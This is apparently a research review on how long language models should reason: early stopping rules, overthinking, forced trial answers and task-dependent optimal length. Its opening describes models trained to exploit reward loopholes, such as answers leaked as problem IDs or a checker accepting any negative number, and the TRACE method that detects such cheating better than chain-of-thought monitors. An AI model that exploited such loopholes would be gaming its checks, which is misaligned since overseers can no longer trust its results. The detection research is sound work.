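A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the full reward at every cut and score 1. A model whose forced answers earn nothing until 80% of the way through its reasoning, and the full reward from then on, scores 0.2. The method adapts Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test, but measures reward instead of agreement with the final answer.

Wang and colleagues created known cases of cheating by training models on mathematics problems with a built-in loophole. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number. They identified cheating in the first version by replacing the correct answer in the prompt with a wrong number and checking whether the model then failed.

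TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 on a three-billion-parameter model trained with the disguised answers. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are cheating with the share of cheating responses that are flagged. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the chains of thought levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE stayed at about 0.6, while a monitor that read the text stayed below 0.1. Trace length did not distinguish the cheating model from an honest one.

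The score can also help find a loophole that nobody knew about. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model correctly picked out the problem IDs. The same comparison failed when the text-reading monitor sorted the responses.

A model can also reach its answer early without cheating. Wang and colleagues note that overthinking raises the score, as do tasks that a model can solve in a single pass and questions with few possible answers. On GSM8K, one step was usually enough for Qwen3, so it would look suspicious if judged by the sufficient prefix alone. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each score with the same model's average before training. That threshold fails if the model was already cheating at the start, and it flags honest responses if training has merely made the model wordier. They suggest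 measuring the effect of wordiness on problems with no loophole, but have not tested that correction.

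## Answers that change as reasoning goes on

A model that can answer correctly partway through a trace may still finish with a wrong answer. Stopping early would keep some of those correct answers, but it would also prevent later corrections. The possible benefit depends on whether the model more often abandons correct answers or fixes wrong ones, and on whether the text so far shows which will happen.

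### Right answers that models lose

Caldarella and colleagues tested five models that take images as input on six sets of visual questions, forcing an answer after every step of each reasoning trace. They measured the rate of harmful overthinking, $H$, which is the share of all problems on which the model had the right answer after some step but ended with a wrong one.

*Hindsight stopping* means ending a trace at a point that can be found only by knowing the right answer or the rest of the trace. Caldarella and colleagues stop at the first right answer, so a problem counts as solved if the model had it right at any cut. It follows that

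$$\text{accuracy with hindsight stopping} = \text{ordinary accuracy} + H.$$

The gain from hindsight stopping and the rate of lost answers are therefore the same quantity. It averaged about 10 points for the image models. For R1-VL, it was 7.8 points on AI2D's diagrams, 15.7 on MathVerse and 23.3 on MathVision, a harder set of visual math problems.

The gains were larger for the two text-only models. The last column divides the lost answers by all the wrong final answers.

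| Model | Test | Full trace | Hindsight stopping | Lost answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 50% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 80% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 57% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 55% |

To find out what went wrong in 4,842 harmful traces from the image models, Caldarella and colleagues had a judge model compare each full trace with its last correct prefix. The models misread the image the second time, or changed their answer for no good reason, more often than they made arithmetic slips, which were never the most common cause for any model on any test. In a question about a food web, one model correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It then switched its answer to herring, even though it had explained that herring would increase.

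They also report that, about 100 steps after the first right answer, the chance that the answer is still right is only around 20%. That figure probably overstates the risk of continuing. The image models' traces average 17 steps, so the few that run for another 100 are likely to be ones where the reasoning was already going wrong.

### How much of the loss is luck

Qwen3's AIME result, 58.3% against 91.7%, is the most striking in the study but also one of the least certain, because it may rest on as few as 12 attempts. If so, the two figures differ by four attempts, and a 95% interval for the rate of lost answers runs from about 10% to 65%.

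Taking the first right answer also rewards lucky guesses. If a model guessed blindly and independently at each of the roughly 373 steps in a trace, it would land on the correct one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers at least once in 31% of traces. Blind luck must contribute far less than that, because real forced answers repeat each other. But a model halfway through a problem may also guess the right number from an unfinished or faulty argument, and hindsight stopping counts that problem as solved.

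As described earlier, Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost right answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are more likely.

The reply is partly convincing, but a model can lose a correct answer only on a problem it ends up getting wrong, so a harder test leaves more room for losses. The table accounts for this by giving losses as a share of errors. For InternS1, that share is about the same on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, as on AIME, which is free-form. Only Qwen3 still shows a difference between the two tests, and its AIME sample is very small.

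Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, found the reverse pattern. Where one stopping method had produced a right answer, they checked the answers that other methods produced later in the same trace. In all five models, these later answers were wrong more often on GPQA (6.0% to 19.5%) than on AIME 2026 (0.8% to 9.6%). The models had up to 2,048 tokens to write each answer, so a right answer in this setup was more likely to come from solving the problem. Comparing question formats therefore doesn't show how much of the loss is due to luck.

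Sampling several answers at the same cut gives a more direct test. Nguyen and colleagues chose random cuts in each trace and drew eight answers at every one, which gives an estimate $\hat p_k$ of the chance of a right answer at cut $k$. If further reasoning never hurt, the true chances would never fall from one cut to a later one. Sampling noise makes the estimates fall sometimes anyway, so the researchers measured the average drop over all pairs of the $K$ cuts,

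$$A=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}\max(\hat p_a-\hat p_b,\,0),$$

and subtracted the drop that noise alone would cause if the true chances never fell.

The remainder averaged 1.17 percentage points, and was 3.56 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. So models lose right answers for reasons other than chance. The measure is small partly because it averages over every pair of cuts. A trace that went from always right to always wrong at its midpoint would score about 50 points, so the average is equivalent to roughly one such trace in 40. Milder declines spread over more traces would give the same figure.

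Hindsight stopping also gains less over full reasoning when there are fewer stopping points to choose from. Nguyen and colleagues tested only 12 thinking budgets, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and for each problem chose the smallest budget that gave a right answer. In mathematics and science, this scored 6 to 10 points above full reasoning. On two tests of factual accuracy, the gap for R1-Qwen3-8B was 19 points, from 54.0% to 73.0%. One of those tests, HaluEval, has only two possible answers per question, so a model that made a new guess under each budget would almost always be right at least once.

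### Waiting for answers to agree

A *stopping rule* determines when to end the reasoning using only the trace so far. At each checkpoint, software computes a signal from that trace and compares it with a preset criterion. If the signal meets the criterion, the software ends the reasoning and the model answers. Otherwise, the software discards any trial answer so that it can't influence the rest of the trace, and the model continues from where it was.

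The simplest signal is agreement between forced answers. Liu and Wang's 2025 rule forces an answer after every sentence and by default stops when ten in a row are the same. Certaindex, which Yichao Fu and colleagues published in 2024 as part of the Dynasor system, forces one at regular token intervals. By default it stops after three identical answers if none of them comes with a hedging word such as "wait".

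Lorup applied the agreement rule to Qwen3.5-9B's forced answers, which were taken every 2,048 tokens, and compared it with stopping each trace at the point where its answer stopped changing. The latter is a second kind of hindsight stopping, and it leaves accuracy unchanged. The token figures include the tokens used to generate the forced answers.

| Problems | Stopping point | Tokens used (share of full trace) | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
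|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | Answer fixed (hindsight) | 44% | 0 |
| Hard set | Three agree | 45% | −9.2 points (−11.1 to −7.4) |
| Hard set | Two agree | 30% | −13.7 points (−15.9 to −11.5) |
| Confirmation set | Answer fixed (hindsight) | 35% | 0 |
| Confirmation set | Three agree | 56% | −2.4 points (−3.2 to −1.6) |
| Confirmation set | Two agree | 40% | −4.5 points (−5.6 to −3.5) |

On the hard set, stopping after three matching answers uses almost exactly as many tokens as hindsight stopping but loses 9.2 points of accuracy. The rule stops some traces too soon and lets others continue after their answer is fixed. On the easier confirmation set, it loses less accuracy but saves only 44% of the tokens, compared with 65% for hindsight stopping.

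More frequent checks can lower accuracy more, because answers taken close together are more likely to agree. *CALM* (October 2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, with checks at step boundaries. At the first agreement, the forced answers were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the full traces.

Caldarella and colleagues also tried the rule on their image models. Stopping after two unchanged answers cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1 and accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. When the rule required five unchanged answers, they report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of it. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking is the share of problems the model had right at any point, and shortening the same traces can't increase that share. The reported figures add up to 76.6% without the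 rule and 82.7% with it, so the study must have counted something differently.

To test whether these settings were just badly chosen, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tried 3,520 versions of the agreement rule on the same stored traces. The versions differed in how many answers they compared, what share had to agree, how often they checked and how soon the first check came. The traces came from Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

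Before running the search, they set three targets, the strictest of which was to save at least 10% of the tokens while losing no more than one point. No rule met any of the three. Only 40 rules lost one point or less, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. Saving 10% meant losing at least 2.7 points, and saving 30% meant losing 11.8.

The result is not clear-cut, because the averages give a test of six or eight problems as much weight as one of 100. When every problem counts equally, the best rule within a one-point loss saves 9.1%, just short of the 10% target. Agreement can safely save something, but much less than the amount of unneeded reasoning in the traces suggests.

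Certaindex did far worse on the same traces. In Mo and colleagues' reproduction, its default setting saved 77% to 90% of the tokens but lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy. It stopped nearly every trace, usually very early. They note that Certaindex's original results came from an easier test, where answers stop changing sooner.

### Why repeated answers can still be provisional

In one of Mo and colleagues' examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gives the wrong answer, 37, at ten checks in a row. A rule that requires three matching answers stops it at token 256. Without the rule, the model goes on to reach the correct answer, 46.

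A model forced to answer while it is still setting up the problem produces a placeholder, and it may well produce the same one 64 tokens later because very little has changed. The two answers come from nearly the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence. In a majority vote over separate traces, by contrast, one attempt can avoid another's mistake.

Mo and colleagues checked this by forcing answers from the same prefix with two differently worded cues. If the model had settled on an answer, right or wrong, both cues should produce it. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither cue was noticeably better at eliciting right answers, so one bad cue does not explain the disagreement.

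In the same study, two people labeled 134 cases in which the model's forced answers agreed with each other but were wrong. In 57% of them, the model had not reached a conclusion, and the forced answer was a guess or an intermediate value. Another 19% were formatting artifacts, such as an option letter for a question with no options. Only 25% were wrong conclusions the model had settled on. The traces were limited to 3,072 tokens and the rule compared only a few answers, so unfinished reasoning probably looks more common here than it would under a stricter rule.

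Mo and colleagues followed 1,500 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500. The first time three answers in a row matched and had no hedging words, the answer was right 50.5% of the time, while the final answers were right 90.7% of the time. In 736 traces, the model changed its answer after three such matches, and 84% of those traces still ended correctly.

Further reasoning can spoil a right answer, which is harmful overthinking, but it can also correct a wrong one. Mo and colleagues counted both outcomes for a rule that stops a trace after 12 matching answers and saves 32% of the tokens. The rule stopped 216 traces on an answer that the model would later have changed. The change would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these traces, spoiled a right one in 16, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 45.

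The count leaves out traces that hit the token limit. If those count as wrong, the rule saves 57 right answers instead of 16, still far fewer than the 155 corrections it prevents. Some imbalance is inevitable when most traces end correctly, because there are more correct final answers to lose. But that is also when people would want to use such a rule.

Requiring longer agreement before stopping helps only up to a point. When a single forced answer is enough to stop, 60% of the stops fall on an answer that later changes. Requiring 24 matching answers reduces that share to 7%, but it also reduces the saving from 92% to 13%. Requiring 30 does not reduce the share further.

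Agreement is much more informative once the trace has ended, because the model has already done all its checking and no later correction can get lost. Lorup used agreement to decide whether a problem needs a second attempt. If a trace finishes naturally and its last two forced answers match the final one, the system accepts that answer. If not, it draws a second trace, and a third if the first two disagree. Lorup tested this on 2,310 problems with Concise-9B, the version of Qwen3.5-9B that Lorup trained to write less. The system solved 1,979 problems, compared with 1,984 for one that always draws at least two traces, and used 67% as many tokens.

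### Confidence in a trial answer

Confidence can distinguish two traces that give the same trial answer. A model may give the same placeholder answer many times in a row, but never with high confidence. DEER, a method that Chenxu Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, forces a trial answer when the model is about to change direction, typically with a word like "Wait". If the model gives the answer's tokens high enough probabilities, the reasoning ends there.

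Mo and colleagues ran DEER on the traces where all 3,520 agreement rules had failed. At its most cautious selected setting, DEER saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points. DEER differs from those rules in both where it checks and what it measures, so the researchers also varied the two separately. The table shows the largest saving with a loss of at most one point.

| Signal | Checks at regular intervals | Checks at changes of direction |
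|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring confidence, although better-placed checks help too, partly because there are fewer of them to pay for.

DEER's results are less favourable on other models and subjects. With a preset threshold, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 82.1% to 74.0% on Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics and science tests. On their factual tests, it left Qwen3.5-4B at 46.5%, below the 52.4% the model scores without reasoning. *CALM* reports the opposite failure on GPQA, where the threshold was so high that DEER almost never stopped early, and its trial answers slightly increased total tokens for three of four models.

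The first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function header, which a model can write confidently without having solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave trial answers 100 tokens on programming tasks, but most rules still couldn't save much on these tasks without losing accuracy.

### Learned probes

A *learned probe* is a small classifier that predicts whether the model is ready to answer. Its input is usually the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the network computes at the latest token. Researchers train the probe by cutting many traces short on problems with known answers and recording where a forced answer is correct. Running the probe takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate a trial answer.

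Probes work less well on hard problems. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains such a probe and finds that on easy problems its output changes clearly around the point where overthinking begins. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the output does not change sharply. The paper adds that, on harder problems, reasoning after the answer first appears may be needed for self-correction. If so, there may be no clear boundary for a probe to detect.

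*Stop When Reasoning Converges* describes PUMA, a method that combines two signals. A trained detector first checks whether the latest steps repeat earlier ones. Only if they do does PUMA check whether the trial answers agree, because a model that is still producing new ideas may be about to correct itself, even if its answer looks stable. The paper defines a stop as *premature* if the trial answer is wrong but the full trace would have ended with the right one.

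Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on the same stored traces. The table shows the average accuracy of those described here on the mathematics and science tests.

| Method | Signal | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | none | 82.4% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Liu and Wang | Agreement | 74.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Dynasor | Agreement | 70.9% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
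| PUMA | Repetition, then agreement | 79.9% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| DEER | Confidence | 77.3% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| *TERMINATOR* | Learned probe | 45.0% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
| No reasoning | none | 38.1% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Best of 12 budgets (hindsight) | Answer key | 89.4% | 89.1% | 85.3% |

Every method loses accuracy on all three models, though a method that stops sooner also saves more reasoning. The learned probe does worst on gpt-oss-20b and R1-Qwen3-8B, and on the latter it barely beats answering with no reasoning. Some of the loss may come from using the probe on subjects other than mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on mathematics problems for their own models, and *TERMINATOR* reports the best results on problems similar to the training set.

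The savings can also be smaller than they look. After an early stop, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained signs that it was still reasoning, such as "wait" or a new thinking marker, while gpt-oss-20b's answers contained almost none. Forcing an answer also requires the model to process the preceding text again unless the software has saved those computations. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), Mo and colleagues report that one stopping rule saves 32% of the tokens when the software can reuse the computations but uses 121% more through an interface that can't.

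### Treating the decision as optimal stopping

All the rules so far consider whether the present answer is good enough. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, argue that the decision should depend on whether further reasoning is worth its cost. Let $A_i$ be the chance that a forced answer after step $i$ is right, $L_i$ the number of tokens so far and $\lambda$ the price of a token. The value of being at step $i$ is

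$$V_i=\max\{A_i,\ E[V_{i+1}-\lambda(L_{i+1}-L_i)]\}.$$

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the expected value of writing one more step, subtracting the penalty for its length, and then making the best choice again. With $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the penalty for another 1,000 tokens is 0.01, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point.

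Suppose two traces each have a 60% chance of giving the right answer if stopped now. In the first, the model is about to finish a check that would raise the chance to 95% after 2,000 more tokens. That gain of 0.35 outweighs the 0.02 penalty for the extra tokens. In the second, the model is repeating earlier steps and will still be at 60% after 2,000 more tokens. The best policy continues the first trace and stops the second, but a confidence threshold would either stop both or continue both, because their current confidence is the same.

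Ehab and colleagues prove that the best fixed threshold can be worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the threshold rule knows $A_i$ exactly. The proof constructs a pair of states much like these two. It doesn't show how often such pairs occur in real traces, or whether a model can tell them apart from the text so far.

The stopping policy uses a copy of the model's last two layers plus a small output layer to give a probability of stopping at the end of each paragraph. Its training data came from forcing an answer after every paragraph of traces on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The policy is trained to maximize accuracy minus a penalty for the tokens used, while the original model stays unchanged.

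The table gives accuracy for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with mean reasoning tokens in brackets. FlashThink uses a second language model to judge whether the reasoning is complete.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 88.7% (1,219) | 77.4% (3,377) | 48.0% (9,873) |
| Probe for a right answer | 87.5% (724) | 76.9% (2,247) | 47.9% (9,846) |
| Probe for an answer that will not change | 86.6% (708) | 76.6% (2,348) | 47.5% (9,500) |
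| FlashThink | 87.6% (528) | 76.5% (2,027) | 45.3% (8,602) |
| OS-Pruner | 88.0% (496) | 78.1% (1,325) | 47.1% (9,190) |

OS-Pruner removes about 60% of the reasoning on the two easier tests with hardly any change in accuracy. On AIME, it removes 7% and loses 0.9 points. The comparison with other methods slightly favours OS-Pruner, because Ehab and colleagues tried eight token prices for it but only five thresholds, all between 0.7 and 0.9, for the others. Lower thresholds would have let those methods stop sooner.

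The low baseline for MATH-500 is a bigger concern. In the experiments for *CALM*, the same model scored 92.3% with full reasoning, 15 points higher. Ehab and colleagues force every answer into a box, even after a complete trace, and they found that this model often leaves the last part of a problem to work out in its answer. In one trace, it restates how to multiply polynomials but doesn't multiply them. Their method therefore preserves an accuracy that the forced box had already lowered. When they let the model answer freely, it made up for early stops by reasoning in the answer, and the length became much harder to control. Gpt-oss-20b didn't have this problem, but OS-Pruner lowered its MATH-500 accuracy by 2.9 points for a 35% saving.

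### Suppressing second thoughts

Once four trial answers in a row match, *CALM* lets the trace continue but makes the model less likely to write "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm", or bans those words outright. The model can still finish its derivation and change its answer, but it is less likely to start over.

The authors compared this with stopping rules on five mathematics and science tests. These are the averages for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

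| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.6% | 8,254 |
| Liu and Wang | 36.1% | 1,432 |
| Dynasor | 57.4% | 5,565 |
| PUMA | 63.0% | 6,288 |
| DEER | 64.5% | 6,653 |
| *CALM*, words banned | 65.7% | 6,192 |

Across four models, banning the words cut token use by 19% to 25%, and average accuracy was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than with full reasoning. Token use fell in all 20 combinations of model and test, but the accuracy gain is less certain. In a separate trial of the gentler version on the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy varied from 61.9% to 67.1% as the strength of the penalty changed, with no clear pattern. That 5.2-point range is much wider than the gain.

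Von Recum and colleagues found that adding "Wait" helps a model recover from tampered reasoning. This need not conflict with the result here, because they added the word right after the disruption, while the ban begins only after four matching answers. The effect of the ban also depends on which words it covers. On MATH-500, banning the three words left accuracy at 92.3%, the same as full reasoning. Banning five more, including "But", "So" and "However", lowered accuracy to 90.1% and saved fewer tokens.

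## How the best length differs between tasks and models

OS-Pruner removed about 60% of one model's reasoning on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only 7% on AIME. The best length therefore depends heavily on the question. It also depends on the model, although most comparisons between models change several things at once.

### Harder questions

Wu and colleagues tested whether the best chain-of-thought length increases with a question's difficulty. They used chat models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which do not reason by default, on questions from Level 5, the hardest level of MATH. To get solutions of different lengths, they wrote three prompts, ranging from simple to complex, with eight worked examples each, and sampled 20 solutions per question with each prompt. They measured length in steps, counting each non-empty line as one step. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of its 60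 solutions that were wrong, and its best length as the one with the highest accuracy.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between difficulty and best length was 0.57, so difficulty accounts for about a third of the variation in best length. Wu and colleagues started with 100 questions and left out those the model always or never solved. Their reported p-value implies that about 83 remained, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.70 for the correlation. In the eight other combinations of model and test they analyzed, including Llama models and science questions from MMLU, the correlations were all positive but lower, between 0.30 and 0.48.

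Some of this correlation between difficulty and best length could come from how the best length is chosen. Suppose length had no effect on accuracy. On a question that the model nearly always solves, almost every length scores 100%, so if ties go to the shortest, the best length will be short. On a question that it nearly always gets wrong, the top-scoring length will often be one with only one or two solutions, one of which happened to be right. Such lengths are mostly long, because a few solutions run far longer than the rest. Harder questions would then seem to need longer solutions. Choosing the best length from half of the solutions and testing it on the other half would show whether it really is better.

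Truncation evidence from Zhai and colleagues does not have this problem. They grouped the correct MATH-500 traces by the dataset's difficulty levels. The table gives redundancy, with the mean number of steps in the sufficient prefix in brackets.

| Level | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 71.5% (1.6) | 94.7% (1.1) | 73.1% (4.5) | 93.9% (1.0) |
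| 2 | 74.5% (2.1) | 94.2% (1.9) | 68.9% (7.2) | 94.6% (1.4) |
| 3 | 74.9% (5.1) | 91.7% (6.0) | 63.8% (13.1) | 92.5% (6.2) |
| 4 | 64.0% (10.1) | 90.2% (10.3) | 48.0% (21.3) | 89.3% (9.5) |
| 5 (hardest) | 58.9% (19.0) | 84.7% (16.0) | 46.1% (32.3) | 82.6% (30.5) |

Redundancy falls by 10 to 13 points from Level 1 to Level 5 in three of the models and by 27 points in R1-Distill-7B. DeepSeek-R1's redundancy rises until Level 3 and Qwen3's rises slightly at Level 2, although Zhai and colleagues describe all four curves as falling steadily.

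The sufficient prefix changes far more than one would expect from the percentages. Qwen3 needs one step at Level 1 and about 30 at Level 5. Zhai and colleagues say that total trace length grows even faster, but then redundancy would rise with difficulty. Redundancy falls instead, so the sufficient prefix must grow proportionally faster than the trace.

Redundancy probably falls more steeply from Level 1 to Level 5 than the table shows. The measured value at Level 1 is too low because there is no empty prefix, and Qwen3 is already at the minimum of one step there. Excluding failed traces probably makes the value at Level 5 too high.

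### State changes and possible states

A problem can be hard because it takes many steps or because there are many possibilities to distinguish at each step. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separated the two by describing each problem as a *deterministic finite automaton*, an abstract machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows a fixed rule to its next state each time it reads a symbol. For example, a machine that checks whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and makes five moves, one for each digit. The number of moves is the *run length*.

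Lee and colleagues used ten kinds of problem that they could generate at any size. In one, several people swap objects, and the task is to work out who ends up with what. More swaps mean a longer run, and more objects mean more possible states. For each combination of run length and number of states, they grouped a model's responses by length and took the length of the most accurate group as the best.

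The best reasoning length rose with run length in all eleven reported models, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.96 and a reported average of 0.80. Its average correlation with the number of states was only 0.23.

A model that tracks the swaps in writing records the new arrangement after each one. Twenty swaps take 20 updates whether there are three objects or six, although each update is somewhat longer with six. The best length would then depend mainly on the number of swaps, which fits the results.

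The result for run length is firmer than the result for the number of states. Correlations with the number of states range from −0.88 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B, and the average would be 0.34 without R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The measure of states is also rough. For the swapping problem, it is the number of objects, even though five objects can be arranged in 120 ways. In a problem about people who accuse each other of lying, the number of people measures both the run length and the number of states, so that problem cannot separate the two.

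A longer best length also doesn't show that extra length helps. Lee and colleagues gave no instructions about length and took the most probable next token where possible, so the lengths they compare come mostly from different problems of the same size, not from several attempts at one problem. If more swaps make every response longer, the most accurate group will also be longer, even if accuracy is the same at every length.

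A second experiment suggests that length does carry some information about correctness among problems of the same size. Lee and colleagues predicted the best length for new problems from the run length and number of states, then kept only answers close to the predicted length. For DeepSeek-R1, 97.0% of the remaining answers were correct, up from 94.3% before filtering. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve, and no listed model gained more than 3.8 percentage points. The method requires knowing a problem's structure in advance, which is easy for generated puzzles but hard for most real questions.

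### Partly solvable questions

On many questions, almost any chain-of-thought length works equally well. *To Think or Not to Think* (September 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions from GSM8K and MATH500. It classed a question as hard if at most 25% of a model's responses were correct, easy if more than 75% were, and partly solvable in between.

To compare questions with very different typical lengths, the study rescaled the length $L$ of each response,

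$$z=\frac{L-\mu_{\text{right}}}{\sigma_{\text{right}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{right}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of right responses to the same question. A response with $z=0$ is as long as the average right one.

On partly solvable questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below $z=0$ and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. Accuracy on easy questions was high at almost every length, with a small drop for the longest responses. Accuracy on hard questions was low at every length.

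This pattern is partly due to arithmetic. A model that solves a question 95% of the time cannot do badly at many common lengths, and one that solves it 5% of the time cannot do well at many. Measuring lengths relative to the average length of correct responses also tends to put correct responses near zero, especially when there are few of them. But Marjanović and colleagues found the same pattern in a multiplication test where they set the difficulty themselves.

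The finding makes Wu and colleagues' correlation harder to interpret. They excluded only questions with accuracy below 1% or above 99%, so many of the rest were probably easy or hard by the definition above. On those questions length hardly matters, so which length scores highest is largely due to chance.

A larger thinking budget may still help on hard questions, despite the flat result. That result compares responses of the lengths that a model happened to write, and some of Lorup's unfinished traces on hard problems reached the right answer when they were allowed to run longer.

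### Programs, bugs and pictures

Most truncation results come from mathematics, where answers are short and easy to check. Besides the programming problems already described, Huang and colleagues truncated bug-repair traces for real bugs in BugsInPy. The table shows the share of 328 bugs that the reader, Qwen3-32B, fixed.

| Model that wrote the trace | Full trace | First 75% | First 50% | First 25% |
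|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 8.0% | 7.2% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6.8% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 5.1% |

None of the differences is significant, but a full trace leads to only about 24 fixes on average. As explained earlier, a single run would have had to lose at least 13 fixes, more than half, for its difference to be significant. Huang and colleagues are right not to conclude that truncation is safe for bug fixing.

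The averages suggest that the later parts of the traces help. The reader fixed 7.3% of the bugs with full traces, 6.4% with the first half and 5.6% with the first quarter. In separate runs with no reasoning, it fixed 3.5%. Dropping the last three quarters of each trace therefore lost nearly half of the improvement from reasoning. These are differences of a few bugs, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

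Bug-fixing traces may also contain less spare text. Huang and colleagues had people label the function of 3,943 segments from 104 traces. Checks of a proposed solution made up 34.3% of the segments in program writing but only 4.8% in bug fixing, where 46.1% of segments looked for the cause of the failure. A reader can often do without a check that found nothing wrong, but can hardly write a fix without knowing the cause. The sample left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens, which may contain more checking.

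Cutting traces at the first code that looked like a solution showed the same pattern. It removed 31% to 46% of the trace in program writing but only 6% to 17% in bug fixing. Part of this gap may come from the detection method, because the detectors differed between the two kinds of task and a trace with no match counted as having nothing to remove.

Questions about what a picture shows are at the other extreme, since reasoning hardly helped Caldarella and colleagues' image models on AI2D's diagrams. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter image model partly to keep its reasoning short on questions that were easy for it. It averaged 207 tokens on perception tests and 416 on reasoning tests. Without the part of the training that adjusts length to difficulty, the averages were 235 and 470, almost the same ratio, so that part did not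 create the difference.

These are the lengths the model wrote, not the lengths at which it was most accurate. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that long reasoning weakens a model's attention to the image, but does not test it. The best direct evidence for this effect is Caldarella and colleagues' finding that models often abandoned a right answer because they misread the image the second time.

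### Long proofs

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in a controlled test that a chain of thought helped least on problems with very long solutions, where it might be expected to help most. They generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a formal proof that settles whether it is true. They then trained two versions of the same language models to judge the statements, one that writes the proof before its verdict and one that gives the verdict at once.

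Each version was trained only on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested on statements with longer proofs. The four sets of statements differed in *breadth*, the number of distinct statements of a given size, and in *depth*, the number of steps in a proof. In the paper's title, "boule" refers to broad, shallow sets and "baguette" to narrow, deep ones.

Writing the proof helped on the two broad sets, particularly in larger models, but hurt on the two narrow ones. The deepest set used the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if ten pigeons are in nine holes, at least two must share a hole. On that set, the 7-billion-parameter model that answered immediately was up to 50 points more accurate than the one that wrote a proof. Tong and colleagues saw the same reversal in models from Alibaba, Google and Meta.

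Much of the damage seems to come from traces that never end. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements in either direction, but on deep problems they often failed to reach a verdict. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a November summary by two of the researchers, also suggests that long traces "dilute the information needed to reach the right answer."

This need not conflict with Lee and colleagues' result. They chose problem sizes that the models could mostly solve, and on those, longer runs needed longer traces. Tong and colleagues required traces longer than any in training, which the models could not reliably write. A problem can need a long trace even when trying to write one does more harm than good.

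The models also had to imitate proofs generated by a fixed search procedure, including its wrong turns. Such proofs can be exponentially long for pigeonhole problems, although a person can see at once that nine holes are too few for ten pigeons to have one each. A model free to choose its own argument might do much better with a short trace. Tong and colleagues compare only one prescribed style of reasoning with no reasoning, so their experiment cannot show what the best length is.

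### Larger models and shorter solutions

Wu and colleagues also found that the best length falls as models get larger. On MATH Level 5, it was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. For each model, they drew 30 questions at random and sampled 60 solutions per question. The trend was similar on science questions from MMLU and in small models they trained on a made-up addition task.

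The comparison holds much constant, since the models belong to one series and received the same kinds of prompts. But the measurement is coarse, because Wu and colleagues used groups five lines wide to have enough solutions at each length. The whole fall in the best length, from 14 lines to 4, spans about two groups. The amount of reasoning in a line also varies. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may do in one line what a smaller one does in three. Fewer lines therefore may not mean fewer tokens.

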